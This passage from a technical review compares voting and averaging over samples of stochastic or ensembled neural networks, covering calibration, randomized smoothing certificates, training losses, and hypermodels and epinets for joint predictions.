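If the shares are calibrated, class 0 is right on a fraction q of these inputs, and a single network is wrong on those with probability 1 − q. On the remaining fraction 1 − q, it is wrong with probability q. Its total error is again 2q(1 − q). For q = 0.8, both rates are 32%, but the majority vote is wrong on only 20% of these inputs.

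If the calibration is imperfect, the two rates differ by at most the calibration error summed over all classes. For 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, this error was 0.098 and the actual difference was 0.030. With two networks, a vote share can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the calibration error rose to 0.45. Jiang and colleagues were surprised that a single pair still gave a good estimate. It did so because disagreement varied little between pairs.

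They also tested networks on unfamiliar kinds of images, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For networks first trained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched the error in most combinations of training and test images. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

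### The reply by Kirsch and Gal

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this reasoning is circular. The average disagreement is the error that the group of networks predicts for itself, and calibration means that this prediction is correct. Checking whether the vote shares are calibrated on new inputs requires labels for those inputs, and with labels we could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but say that calibration seems safe to assume on familiar data.

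Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration stays the same across different sets of inputs. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new photographs from the same collection and on CINIC-10, which adds photographs of the same ten classes from ImageNet. In both tests, the calibration error grew as they included photographs on which the networks disagreed more. The error was also larger overall on CINIC-10, so the networks were least calibrated on the photographs where a warning would be most useful.

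Even so, the test error rose almost linearly with the disagreement. Kirsch and Gal accept that this pattern is real, but conclude that the proposed calibration measures do not explain it. Disagreement between trained networks can therefore be a useful estimate of the error rate, but it is not guaranteed to work on a new set of inputs.

Average error and average disagreement can also be equal when the share of votes is a poor guide to individual inputs. Suppose there are two classes and 27 inputs. On 25 of them, 90% of the votes go to the right answer, and on the other two, every vote goes to the wrong one. A single network is wrong 10% of the time on the 25 and always on the two, for an average error of 16.7%. Two networks disagree 18% of the time on the 25 and never on the two, so their average disagreement is also 16.7%. Disagreement therefore estimates the average error exactly, even though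 the majority is right on all the inputs where the vote is divided and wrong on both where it is unanimous.

### Correcting the shares with labelled data

If we have labelled examples that were not used in training, we can measure how often a particular network's winning answer is right at a given vote share. This is called recalibration. Suppose the winner received about 80% of the votes in each of 1,000 held-out cases and was right in 930 of them. We then report a confidence of 93% whenever the vote share is about 80%.

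Random forests are a well-known example. Each consists of many decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple questions about its features. Each tree trains on a random selection of the examples, and each question can use only a random selection of the features. The forest then takes a vote of the trees or averages their class probabilities.

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that random forests tend to give probabilities too far from 0 and 1. If the true probability of a class is close to 0, the forest can match it only if almost every tree votes against the class. But random differences between the trees lead some of them to vote for it, and no tree can cast a negative vote to offset these. The same happens in reverse near 1.

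They corrected the probabilities in two ways. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers that turns the forest's output into a probability. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down, which can correct more kinds of distortion but needs more labelled examples, roughly a thousand or more. After correction, forests were among the best methods they compared.

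Recalibration would also work for the two extreme examples of narrow wins. Labelled data would show that the ball classifier's majority is right even at 56%, and that the winner among 100 classes is right even with a share of 2%. With enough votes, recalibration would therefore turn both shares into a confidence of nearly 100%.

A correction fitted to one number of votes can be badly wrong for another. Suppose half of all inputs lie outside the ball, at twice its radius from the centre, where 56% of votes are "outside" on average. The other half lie inside, at 0.64 times the radius, where the average is 44%. If 14 of 25 votes for a point are "outside", the probability that it really is outside is only 68%. If 140 of 250 are, the probability is 99.9%, although the share is 56% in both cases.

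Recalibration cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if they have the same vote share. A deterministic network always has a vote share of 100%, so if its accuracy is 81%, recalibration would give every answer a confidence of 81%. That confidence is calibrated on average, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. Telling them apart requires other information about the input.

The correction may also fail on inputs unlike those in the labelled data. Kirsch and Gal discuss a related method by Saurabh Garg and colleagues, which sets a confidence threshold so that the fraction of labelled examples below it equals the error rate on those examples. The fraction of new inputs below the threshold is then the estimate of the error rate on the new inputs. This worked better than using disagreement, but it too became less accurate as the new inputs differed more from the labelled data.

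Another risk is using the same labelled data both to choose a voting procedure and to measure its error. The procedure that does best out of many usually owes part of its result to chance. Li and Long compared 25 procedures for a language model and used a standard method to calculate an upper limit for the error of the best one. The error should exceed such a limit 5% of the time, but it did so in 22.5% of random divisions of the data.

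Their own limit takes the selection into account. One first gives each procedure a a weight P(a), before looking at the labelled data, with weights that add up to 1. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all procedures and all numbers n of labelled examples at once:

kl(observed error, true error) ≤ [ln(1/P(a)) + ln(2√n × n(n + 1)/δ)] / n

Here kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins with these probabilities of heads. The term ln(1/P(a)) loosens the bound to account for choosing among many procedures. With four equally weighted procedures, 659 examples and an observed error of 3.9%, the true error is at most 10.9% with 95% confidence. This guarantee is about correctness, but it applies to the average over similar inputs rather than to any single answer, and it requires labels.

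### Randomized smoothing

For one kind of voting network, the vote share gives a guarantee about a single input, without any labels. The guarantee concerns adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to change the network's answer. They can be too small for a person to see.

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. It makes each copy by adding an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every number in the input. The seed is this noise. An ordinary classifier classifies each copy, and the final answer is the class it picks most often.

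Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the long-run winner stays the same for every change to the input that is smaller than the certified radius

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the long-run vote share of the winner, p_B is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input numbers. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. For comparison, a change of size 1 could shift one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum, or 1,000 values by about 3% of their range.

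| Winner's share | Runner-up's share | Certified radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0199 | 0.0099 | 0.07 |
| 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.16 |

The guarantee works because a small change to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. With two classes, the winner loses the most votes if the boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to the change. In that worst case, a change of size s reduces the winner's share from p_A to

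Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ)

With a share of 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a change of 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the votes, and the share can fall to 50% only when the change reaches 0.64. Using the formula doesn't require knowing how the classifier works. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), earlier guarantees for smoothing were valid but smaller than necessary, and Cohen and colleagues were the first to prove the best possible one. No larger radius is valid without further information about the classifier.

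The argument depends on adding this noise to the input, so it does not apply to the vote shares of a network with random weights. Nor does it apply to a deterministic network, whose votes all agree even where a tiny change to the input would reverse them.

### Abstaining when the vote is too close

In practice, we know the long-run shares only approximately, so Cohen and colleagues let the network abstain. Their procedure counts the votes for the top two classes and tests whether the difference could plausibly have arisen if their long-run shares were equal. It answers only if the test rules this out, which keeps the chance of naming a class other than the long-run winner to at most 0.1%. A result of 60 votes to 40 would not be enough. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of photographs when it used 100 votes per photograph, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

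Calculating a certified radius takes many more votes. The procedure first uses 100 votes to guess the winner. It then draws 100,000 new votes to find a lower limit for the winner's share, and counts all the remaining votes as going to a single rival. If the lower limit is 50% or less, it abstains. It would abstain in the example with 100 classes and a winning share of 2%, even though the exact shares justify a small radius.

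Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius, because more votes might have included a few dissenting ones. With σ = 0.5 and a 0.1% chance of error, 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of 0.75, and 100,000 certify 1.9.

### Stable answers can be wrong

The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same within the radius, but that answer may be wrong. For example, a classifier that answers "cat" to everything has a vote share of 100% and an unlimited radius, yet it is wrong on every photograph of a dog.

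Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy, the fraction of test inputs on which the answer is both right and certified at a given radius. Measuring it requires labels. On ImageNet it was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3, using the best noise level for each radius. More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the image. Even with no stability required, accuracy fell from 67% to 44% as the noise level σ rose from 0.25 to 1.

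In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) certified answers as stable at a radius of 0.14 for 70.1% of ImageNet photographs. Certified accuracy, the share of photographs with answers both certified and correct, was only 56.1%. The other 14 percentage points were certified but wrong, or one in five certified answers.

The certificate can also understate stability. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared certified accuracy with the results of actual attacks. In every test, the rate at which the network withstood attacks was higher than its certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of this difference arises because the attack results leave out inputs on which the network was already wrong.

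Other recent work extends the method or reduces the computation it needs. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers inputs that combine continuous data, such as images, with discrete data, such as text. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certification vote with a single run of the network. In a simple version of their test, an answer passes if the network's confidence in that run is above a threshold, which they set using familiar, unlabelled inputs.

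In the main experiment, this test approved 56.1% of the photographs, compared with 70.1% for ordinary smoothing. After the 50 runs that both methods use to choose the answer, it needed one more run instead of 1,950. Its guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over future inputs, not for each input separately. On average, the test approves an attacker-changed answer in at most 5% of cases.

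## Does it matter whether the samples are averaged or counted?

Averaging and counting can give different answers from the same samples. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the probability of A is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 in three samples. The average is 0.57, so averaging gives A. B is the more probable class in two of the three samples, so counting gives B.

More samples would not make averaging and voting agree. If a third of all seeds give A a probability of 0.9 and the rest give it 0.4, then as the number of samples grows, A's average probability approaches 0.57 while B's vote share approaches 67%, so averaging favors A and voting favors B.

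### Why a Bayesian network averages

If the samples come from the right posterior, their average probability for A is the probability of A given the training data. Answering A is then right in 57% of such cases, and answering B in 43%. No rule can do better than choosing the class with the highest average probability, because an answer of class k is right with probability p̄ₖ, the average for that class.

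The average is also the best confidence to state, because log loss is a proper scoring rule. The expected log loss is 0.68 if the stated confidence in A is 0.57, and 0.80 if it is A's vote share of 1/3.

Voting is equivalent to rounding each sample's probabilities to 0 or 1 before averaging them, which discards how uncertain each sample is. For example, in the one-weight classifier with equally probable weights of −0.5, 1 and 2.5, class 1 gets two of the three votes at every positive x.

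| Input | Probabilities of class 1 | Average | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.56 | 0.52 | 67% |
| x = 1 | 0.38, 0.73, 0.92 | 0.68 | 67% |
| x = 10 | 0.01, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.67 | 67% |

At x = 10 every sample is nearly certain, so rounding changes almost nothing. At x = 0.1 the two labels are almost equally likely, but the vote share is still 67%. The vote share reflects only the disagreement between samples, whereas the average also includes the uncertainty within each one.

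### When counting is safer

Averaging works well only if the samples' probabilities are reasonably accurate. Suppose the first of the three samples is overconfident and should have given A a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.9. The average would then have been 0.47, making B the better answer, which the vote chooses in both cases.

In an extreme case, one sample that gives A a probability of 1 outweighs 99 that give it 0.499, because the average is 0.504. *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) says that voting loses information but is less sensitive to any single network, though a group of similar networks can still dominate the vote.

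A third option is to average the class scores before the softmax. In the first example, A's score is 2.2 above B's in one sample and 0.4 below it in the other two. A's average lead is 0.46, which gives A a probability of 0.61. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compared this with averaging probabilities, in ensembles whose members each process one type of data. Averaging scores was more accurate at every ensemble size. Calibrating the members first made averaging probabilities more accurate, but still less accurate than averaging scores.

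Averaging scores puts no limit on the influence of one sample. If A's score is 2 higher than B's in two samples and 5 lower in the third, the average score favors B. Averaging probabilities chooses A, whose average probability is 0.59, and voting also chooses A because it leads in two of the three samples.

### Two training losses

The order of operations also matters in training. Variational inference takes the log loss of each sample separately, averages these losses and adds a penalty for moving away from the prior. A coin-flipping network averages the probabilities first and then takes the log loss. If p₁ to p_S are the probabilities that S samples give to the right label, the two losses, without the penalty, are

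average of the losses = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_S) / S

loss of the average = −ln((p₁ + … + p_S) / S)

If A is the right label in the example with three samples, the average of the losses is (0.11 + 0.92 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.65, and the loss of the average is −ln 0.57 = 0.57. If B is right, the two values are 1.11 and 0.84. The loss of the average is never higher than the average of the losses, by Jensen's inequality, because the curve of −ln p bends upwards. The two are equal only if all samples give the right label the same probability. Fredsgaard and Schmidt call the difference the ambiguity, which is 0.08 here if A is right.

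*PACᵐ-Bayes* (Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon, 2020) connects the two losses through a third, which averages the probabilities of m samples inside the logarithm and keeps the penalty for diverging from the prior. This is the loss of ordinary variational inference when m = 1, and essentially the loss of a coin-flipping network when m is larger and the penalty is removed.

The penalty protects against overfitting. Morningstar and colleagues fitted a bell curve of fixed width to five data points from a distribution with two peaks. The KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions were from the true distribution, was 9.6 bits for ordinary Bayesian inference, 0.5 bits for the loss of the average without the penalty, and 0.38 bits with the penalty.

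### Why the second loss lets samples specialize

Suppose two samples give the right label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. Training raises the score of the right class in each sample, and the strength of this push for sample s is

(1 − p_s) / S for the average of the losses

p_s(1 − p_s) / (p₁ + … + p_S) for the loss of the average

With the first loss, the push is 0.05 for the good sample and 0.5 for the bad one, so training concentrates on the bad sample. With the second, the push is 0.10 for the good sample and 0.01 for the bad one, so training mostly leaves the bad sample alone as long as another sample does well on the example.

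The network from the earlier discussion of seeds can handle only one of two inputs at a time, and the seed determines which. Suppose it gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on the input it handles and 0.5 on the other. The table shows both losses, averaged over the two inputs.

| Seed | Average of the losses | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 or 2 at random | 0.35 | 0.29 |

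Only the second loss rewards the network for using its seed, because it scores the samples together rather than one by one.

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) explains when the two losses lead to different results with plenty of data. The exact posterior minimizes the average of the losses plus the prior penalty, over all possible distributions. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026) gives the same objective for distributions over functions instead of weights. As data accumulate, the penalty matters less and the posterior generally concentrates on the single best set of weights. The loss of the average leads to the same set if it describes the data correctly, but generally keeps a mixture if no single set does.

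An example is the one-weight classifier with recording errors, where 10% of the labels at x = 10 were wrong. The posterior concentrated on w = 1, which gives label 1 a probability of almost 1 and has a log loss of 1.0 per example. A mixture with about 90% of the probability on w = 1 and 10% on w = −0.5 gives label 1 the correct probability of 0.9 and has a log loss of 0.33.

The 10% in this mixture is roughly the share of labels that the weight −0.5 describes best, not the probability that −0.5 is the true weight. McLatchie and colleagues interpret such distributions this way in general. The mutual information therefore stays at 0.32 nats even with unlimited data, although the uncertainty comes entirely from noisy labels. After training on the loss of the average, disagreement between samples need not indicate uncertainty that more data could reduce.

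Morningstar and colleagues compared the two losses, both with the prior penalty, on three artificial problems. They trained small Bayesian networks on 10,000 examples each and deliberately gave them a wrong assumption about the outcomes. The table shows the KL divergence between the true distribution and the predictions.

| Wrong assumption | Average of the losses | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|
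| The noise is weaker than it really is | 46.2 | 0.2 |
| The noise is the same everywhere | 20.33 | 0.03 |
| Outcomes have one peak instead of two | 14.21 | 0.15 |

The loss of the average did far better because the variation between samples made up for the missing noise or the missing peak. These problems suit it unusually well. An image classifier can already assign any probabilities to its classes with a single set of weights, so the variation has less to make up for. Morningstar and colleagues still found that the loss of the average gave better predictions for image classifiers.

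Training this way has drawbacks. McLatchie and colleagues note that their version cannot be updated from only its current distribution and one new example, as a Bayesian posterior can. Fredsgaard and Schmidt mention another problem, learner collusion, in which jointly trained networks become more diverse without predicting new data better. They train the members of an ensemble separately and then tune them jointly, for example by stopping training when the averaged prediction no longer improves. This mostly worked as well as or better than tuning each member separately.

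### Confidence after training for a vote

The loss of the average is the log loss of p̄, which is a proper scoring rule. On average over inputs like the training examples, it is lowest when p̄ equals the true probabilities. A network trained for voting can therefore learn usable confidence estimates, even if nobody intended it to. The network can still overfit, so calibration on new inputs is not guaranteed.

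The loss does not constrain the vote share in this way. Suppose A is the right answer for 70% of inputs that look alike to the network. All three networks in the table have p̄ = 0.7 for A, so they all have the lowest possible loss.

| Probability of A in the samples | Average | Vote share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 in all of them | 0.7 | 100% |
| 1 in 70% of them, 0 in the rest | 0.7 | 70% |
| 1 in 45% of them, 0.455 in the rest | 0.7 | 45% |

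The vote share is calibrated only in the second row. In the third, the vote even chooses the wrong class, despite a perfect loss.

Sieradzki and colleagues' training method can bring the vote share and the average closer together by dividing the scores by a constant τ before the softmax. As τ shrinks, each sample's probabilities approach 0 and 1. With τ = 0.1, for example, a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.9998. The loss is then computed on something close to the vote share. But the paper used τ = 1 in most experiments, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

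Averaging does not always improve calibration either. An ensemble can be underconfident even if its members are well calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) found that averaging also lowered confidence with Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG. Lower confidence improves calibration only if the individual predictions were overconfident.

### Voting with dropout

Sieradzki and colleagues tested both averaging and voting on ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier. It had dropout after every other activation layer and before the last layer, and each dropout layer switched off half of its units. They trained it either in the standard way or with the loss of the average, which they call majority training. They then made predictions with dropout off, by averaging the outputs of several samples, and by voting.

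The table gives the accuracy in percent, with standard deviations based on three training runs.

| Training | Prediction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dropout off | 87.82 ± 0.65 | 50.90 ± 0.03 |
| Standard | Average | 88.61 ± 0.10 | 53.66 ± 0.24 |
| Standard | Vote | 88.37 ± 0.18 | 53.31 ± 0.16 |
| Majority | Dropout off | 89.70 ± 0.39 | 47.92 ± 1.78 |
| Majority | Average | 90.49 ± 0.12 | 56.49 ± 0.57 |
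| Majority | Vote | 90.20 ± 0.14 | 60.16 ± 0.67 |

After standard training, averaging the samples and voting both helped a little. Averaging, which here is ordinary Monte Carlo dropout, did slightly better than voting on both data sets.

Majority training had different effects on the two data sets. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points even with dropout off, and voting added only another 0.5. Averaging was again slightly better than voting. The paper's results summary gives 90.49% as the coin-flipping network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but that figure comes from averaging.

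On CIFAR-100 with dropout off, the majority-trained network was three points less accurate than the standard one, but with voting it was nine points more accurate. Voting raised its accuracy by 12 points.

CIFAR-100 after majority training is also the only case where voting clearly beat averaging, by 3.7 points. This is surprising, because the training loss averages probabilities. The paper describes the averaging only as the mean of the network's outputs, which could be either the probabilities or the scores before the softmax. If the scores were averaged, a few samples with extreme scores may have dominated the result, and the test did not compare voting with averaging probabilities.

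The gain from 50.90% to 60.16% looks less impressive when compared with another result in the same paper. The deterministic network compared with the depth-20 hypernetwork had no dropout and reached 67.68% on CIFAR-100, 7.5 points higher than the vote and 16.8 points higher than the dropout network with dropout off.

The comparison is rough because the architectures differ. The paper gives the deterministic network's depth in blocks in one place and apparently in layers in another, so that network may be considerably larger than ResNet20. Still, the low starting point suggests that such heavy dropout greatly hurt performance and that voting recovered only part of the loss. The experiment shows that training for a vote can make good use of a noisy network, but it doesn't show that adding noise and voting beats a good deterministic network.

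Majority training also runs the network many times per photograph at each step, so the two kinds of training used different amounts of computation. Sieradzki and colleagues measured only accuracy, so we cannot tell whether the vote shares or the averages would have been the better measure of confidence.

### A comparison that scored the probabilities

Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, did score the probabilities. The study combined six networks of different designs, each of which sorts brain scans into three tumor types and "no tumor". The table gives the results for 1,600 test images.

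| Method | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six | 95.44% | 0.207 |
| Vote of the six | 95.44% | 0.422 |
| Best single network on the validation data | 95.38% | 0.270 |

Averaging and voting were equally accurate, but voting had about twice the log loss of averaging, and a higher log loss than a single network. Averaging also had the lowest calibration error of all the methods, at 0.019.

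However, the vote's exact log loss of 0.422 means little, because it must depend on how the calculation replaced vote shares of zero. All six networks were wrong on 52 test images, so the right class received no votes and the log loss should have been infinite. Such zeros are common with only six voters and would be rarer with many more samples.

The equal accuracies are not surprising, because any two of the networks gave the same answer on at least 95% of the images. Other separately trained models also tend to give similar predictions. In *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, Wang (2026) trained five models of different types, each on 60% of the available features. On three data sets, the average correlation between their predictions was between 0.96 and 0.98.

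The brain scans were also easier than new patients' scans would be, because 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data. Each of the six networks was trained separately on its own loss, so the study compares ways of combining ordinary networks rather than ways of combining samples from a network trained to vote.

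## Can random inputs express the same uncertainty as random weights?

Most Bayesian neural networks draw random weights, whereas the transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained receive random numbers as extra inputs. The two arrangements are often interchangeable. Suppose a unit in the first layer of a network computes 2x + 0.5r + 1, where x is the ordinary input and r is a random one. For every value of r, it gives the same result as a unit that receives only x and has a random bias of 1 + 0.5r. (The bias is the constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs.)

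A network with random inputs can also approximate one with random weights. If a network multiplies x by the random weight 0.8 + 0.1r, the result is a fixed function of x and r. A large enough network with fixed weights can approximate that function if it receives x and r as inputs.

The meaning of disagreement between samples therefore depends on how training shapes the seed's effect and on whether several predictions share a seed. Knowing where the random numbers enter the network is not enough to determine it.

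### Predictions that share a seed

Someone might believe that a coin is fair, or that it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both beliefs give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to show the importance of joint predictions, which give probabilities for several outcomes together.

| Belief | Next toss is heads | Next two tosses are heads |
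|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Two heads or two tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A network can express the second belief by giving heads a probability of 1 if its seed is positive and 0 if the seed is negative. If both tosses share a seed, half of all seeds give two heads and the other half give two tails. With a fresh seed for each toss, the predictions become independent, and the probability of two heads falls to 0.25.

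The difference grows with the number of tosses. In a similar example from *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), tails has a probability of 1/3 under both beliefs. Ten tails in a row then have a probability of 1 in 59,049 if the tosses are independent, but 1 in 3 if both sides of the coin are the same.

For n inputs, the joint prediction of a network with a shared seed is

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = average over r of [p(y₁ | x₁, r) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, r)]

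A Bayesian network does the same when it draws one set of weights and uses it for all the inputs.

Accuracy and calibration assess predictions one at a time, so they cannot distinguish the two beliefs, but the difference can affect decisions. Suppose we earn a dollar for every head in ten tosses, and before each toss we can choose between a fair coin and one that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Always tossing the fair coin earns $5 on average. If we instead toss the other coin first, keep it if it lands heads and otherwise switch to the fair coin, we earn an average of 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $4.50 = $7.25.

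*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves that perfect single predictions can even lead to decisions no better than random guessing. In the simplest case, we guess two tosses of the coin with identical sides and win if exactly one guess is right. Guessing heads once and tails once always wins. But if we treat the tosses as independent, all four pairs of guesses seem to win half the time, so we have no reason to choose a pair that always wins.

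Accurate joint predictions prevent this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on a joint prediction gives an average reward at most √(2 × KL) below the best possible, where KL is the prediction's divergence from the exact Bayesian prediction. For example, a divergence of 0.02 nats lowers the average reward by at most 0.2.

### Turning a seed into weights

A hypermodel, as Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues (2020) define it in *Hypermodels for Exploration*, is any function that turns a seed into the weights of another network. Hypernetworks are one kind. An ensemble is another, in which the seed picks a member. A linear hypermodel computes

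w(r) = a + Br

where r is a list of standard normal numbers, a holds the average weights, and B determines how each weight depends on the seed. For a network with a million weights and a seed of 30 numbers, a and B contain 31 million numbers, as many as an ensemble of 31 networks. But the hypermodel can generate any number of different networks.

If the network f predicts a number, training minimizes this loss, averaged over seeds:

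sum over examples of (y + σc·r − f(x; w(r)))² / (2σ²) + ‖w(r) − w₀(r)‖² / (2s²)

Here σ and s are the standard deviations of the label noise and the prior, and w₀(r) is the weights that the seed gave before training. Each example has its own fixed random list c, so c·r shifts its label by a different amount for each seed, as if someone had collected the data again with new noise. The last term keeps each set of weights near its starting point, and the starting points vary like draws from the prior.

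Suppose the network only has to estimate a single number, with σ = 1 and s = 1.5. If the seed is long enough, the estimates from different seeds have these standard deviations:

| Training examples | With shifted labels | Without shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.0007 |

With shifted labels, the spread equals that of the exact posterior. It shrinks as data accumulate, unlike the spread of dropout with a fixed rate. Without the shifts, the spread shrinks too fast, so the samples are close together even though the estimate is still uncertain.

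Dwaracherla and colleagues tested hypermodels on bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses one of many actions and receives a noisy reward. Their programs mostly used Thompson sampling, which means drawing one seed before each choice, predicting every action's reward with that seed and taking the action with the highest prediction. The program keeps trying different actions as long as the predicted best action depends on the seed.

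When the rewards of different actions were unrelated, a linear hypermodel needed 50 to 100 times less computation than an ensemble to do well with many actions. In another test, where a small neural network determined the rewards, ensembles did about as well as the hypermodel when there were 200 actions. They did clearly worse when there were more, and were still worse when enlarged to 300 members. Both methods did better in this test without the shifted labels, even though the spread in the simple example is correct because of the shifts.

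They also prove that a linear hypermodel can approximate essentially any distribution over functions if there are finitely many possible inputs. For K inputs, their construction first gives K random numbers to a large network as extra inputs, then turns each extra input into a random bias, as we did above. The strong-generator theorem by Sieradzki and colleagues covers the opposite case, with a simple network and a complex generator.

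Sieradzki and colleagues count hypermodels as coin-flipping networks because these use randomness to improve performance on a task. But hypermodels use it for Thompson sampling, which involves no vote, and the samples differ because the data are consistent with several reward functions. *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model* (2024) also generates weights from random noise and uses the variance of the predictions to measure epistemic uncertainty. On artificial data, this variance shrank as the training set grew. Sieradzki and colleagues' own hypernetwork also generates weights from a seed, but nothing in its training makes the variance of its predictions reflect epistemic uncertainty.

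### Adding a small network to a trained one

Generating all the weights of a large network from a seed takes a lot of memory. Osband and colleagues instead add a small network, the epinet, to an ordinary one, the base network. The epinet receives the seed and some of the base network's internal values, such as the outputs of its last hidden layer. The class scores are

scores(x, r) = base(x) + learned(x, r) + prior(x, r)

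The last two terms make up the epinet. The prior part has random weights that never change. For each class, the learned part produces a vector of the same length as the seed and takes the dot product of the two. Its outputs start close to zero. The base network does not depend on the seed, so it needs to run only once per input, however many seeds we use.

Training minimizes the log loss of each sample, averaged over seeds, plus a penalty on large weights. As we saw with the transformers, an average loss like this doesn't reward a network for using its seed. But in an epinet, the prior part always depends on the seed. The learned part can cancel this dependence, but training pushes it to do so only as far as needed to fit the examples. Where the examples don't determine the answer, the predictions can still vary with the seed.

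Osband and colleagues prove that an epinet approaches exact Bayesian linear regression as its seed gets longer. The proof uses shifted labels, but they trained their image classifiers with the plain log loss. They argue that the plain loss is good enough for photographs because identical images almost always have the same label. For noisier labels, they suggest leaving out a different random selection of examples for each seed.

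An epistemic neural network expresses epistemic uncertainty through a seed input. "Epistemic Neural Networks" proves that such networks can reproduce the joint predictions of any Bayesian neural network. A Bayesian neural network with the same base network cannot always reproduce the predictions of an epistemic neural network. For example, if the base network can represent only straight lines through the origin, random weights can only change the slope, while an epinet can also move the line up and down. Giving the base network a random bias removes this limitation.

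### Do joint predictions improve?

The Neural Testbed compares methods on artificial problems in which a random neural network assigns one of two classes to points in a plane. Each method trains on 1 to 1,000 labelled points. The table gives the calibration error and the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the predictions, for one label and for ten labels together.

| Method | Calibration error | KL, one label | KL, ten labels |
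|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods were about equally good at predicting single labels. At predicting ten labels jointly, ordinary ensembles, dropout and Bayes by Backprop were hardly better than a single deterministic network. Adding a fixed random function to each member of an ensemble, like the prior part of an epinet, improved joint predictions a great deal. Osband and colleagues then used the methods for Thompson sampling with 1,000 actions, leaving out MCMC because it required too much computation. Methods with better joint predictions received more reward, but the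 quality of single-label predictions did not correlate significantly with reward.

The nearly equal calibration errors are unusual because averaging over samples can greatly improve calibration, as it did with IVON. Osband and colleagues suggest that this may be because they tuned the methods for KL divergence rather than calibration error, or because the networks had the same design as the ones that produced the labels. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) added the epinet to this benchmark and found that it matched large ensembles with orders of magnitude less computation.

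On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues added epinets with a seed of 30 numbers to trained image classifiers. The epinet trained for 9 passes through the data, compared with 90 for the base network. The combined model had a much better joint log loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer weights than two of those networks. Each prediction ran the epinet with 1,000 seeds, which took less than half of the total computation. Adding the epinet barely changed the accuracy and log loss of single predictions.

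However, each list of ten inputs in the joint test on ImageNet contained copies of only two photographs, so the test mostly checks whether a network's joint predictions treat copies of a photograph as having the same label. For example, if a photograph appears ten times and every seed gives the right label a probability of 0.6, the joint probability of the ten right labels is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. If 60% of the seeds give the right label a probability of 1 and the others give it 0, the average is still 0.6, but the joint probability rises to 0.6. Cropping and flipping the copies at random led to similar results, but it remains unclear how well epinets capture connections between different photographs.

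Hypermodels and epinets are both still in use. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) includes them in its experiments on choosing which data to label, though with very small networks.

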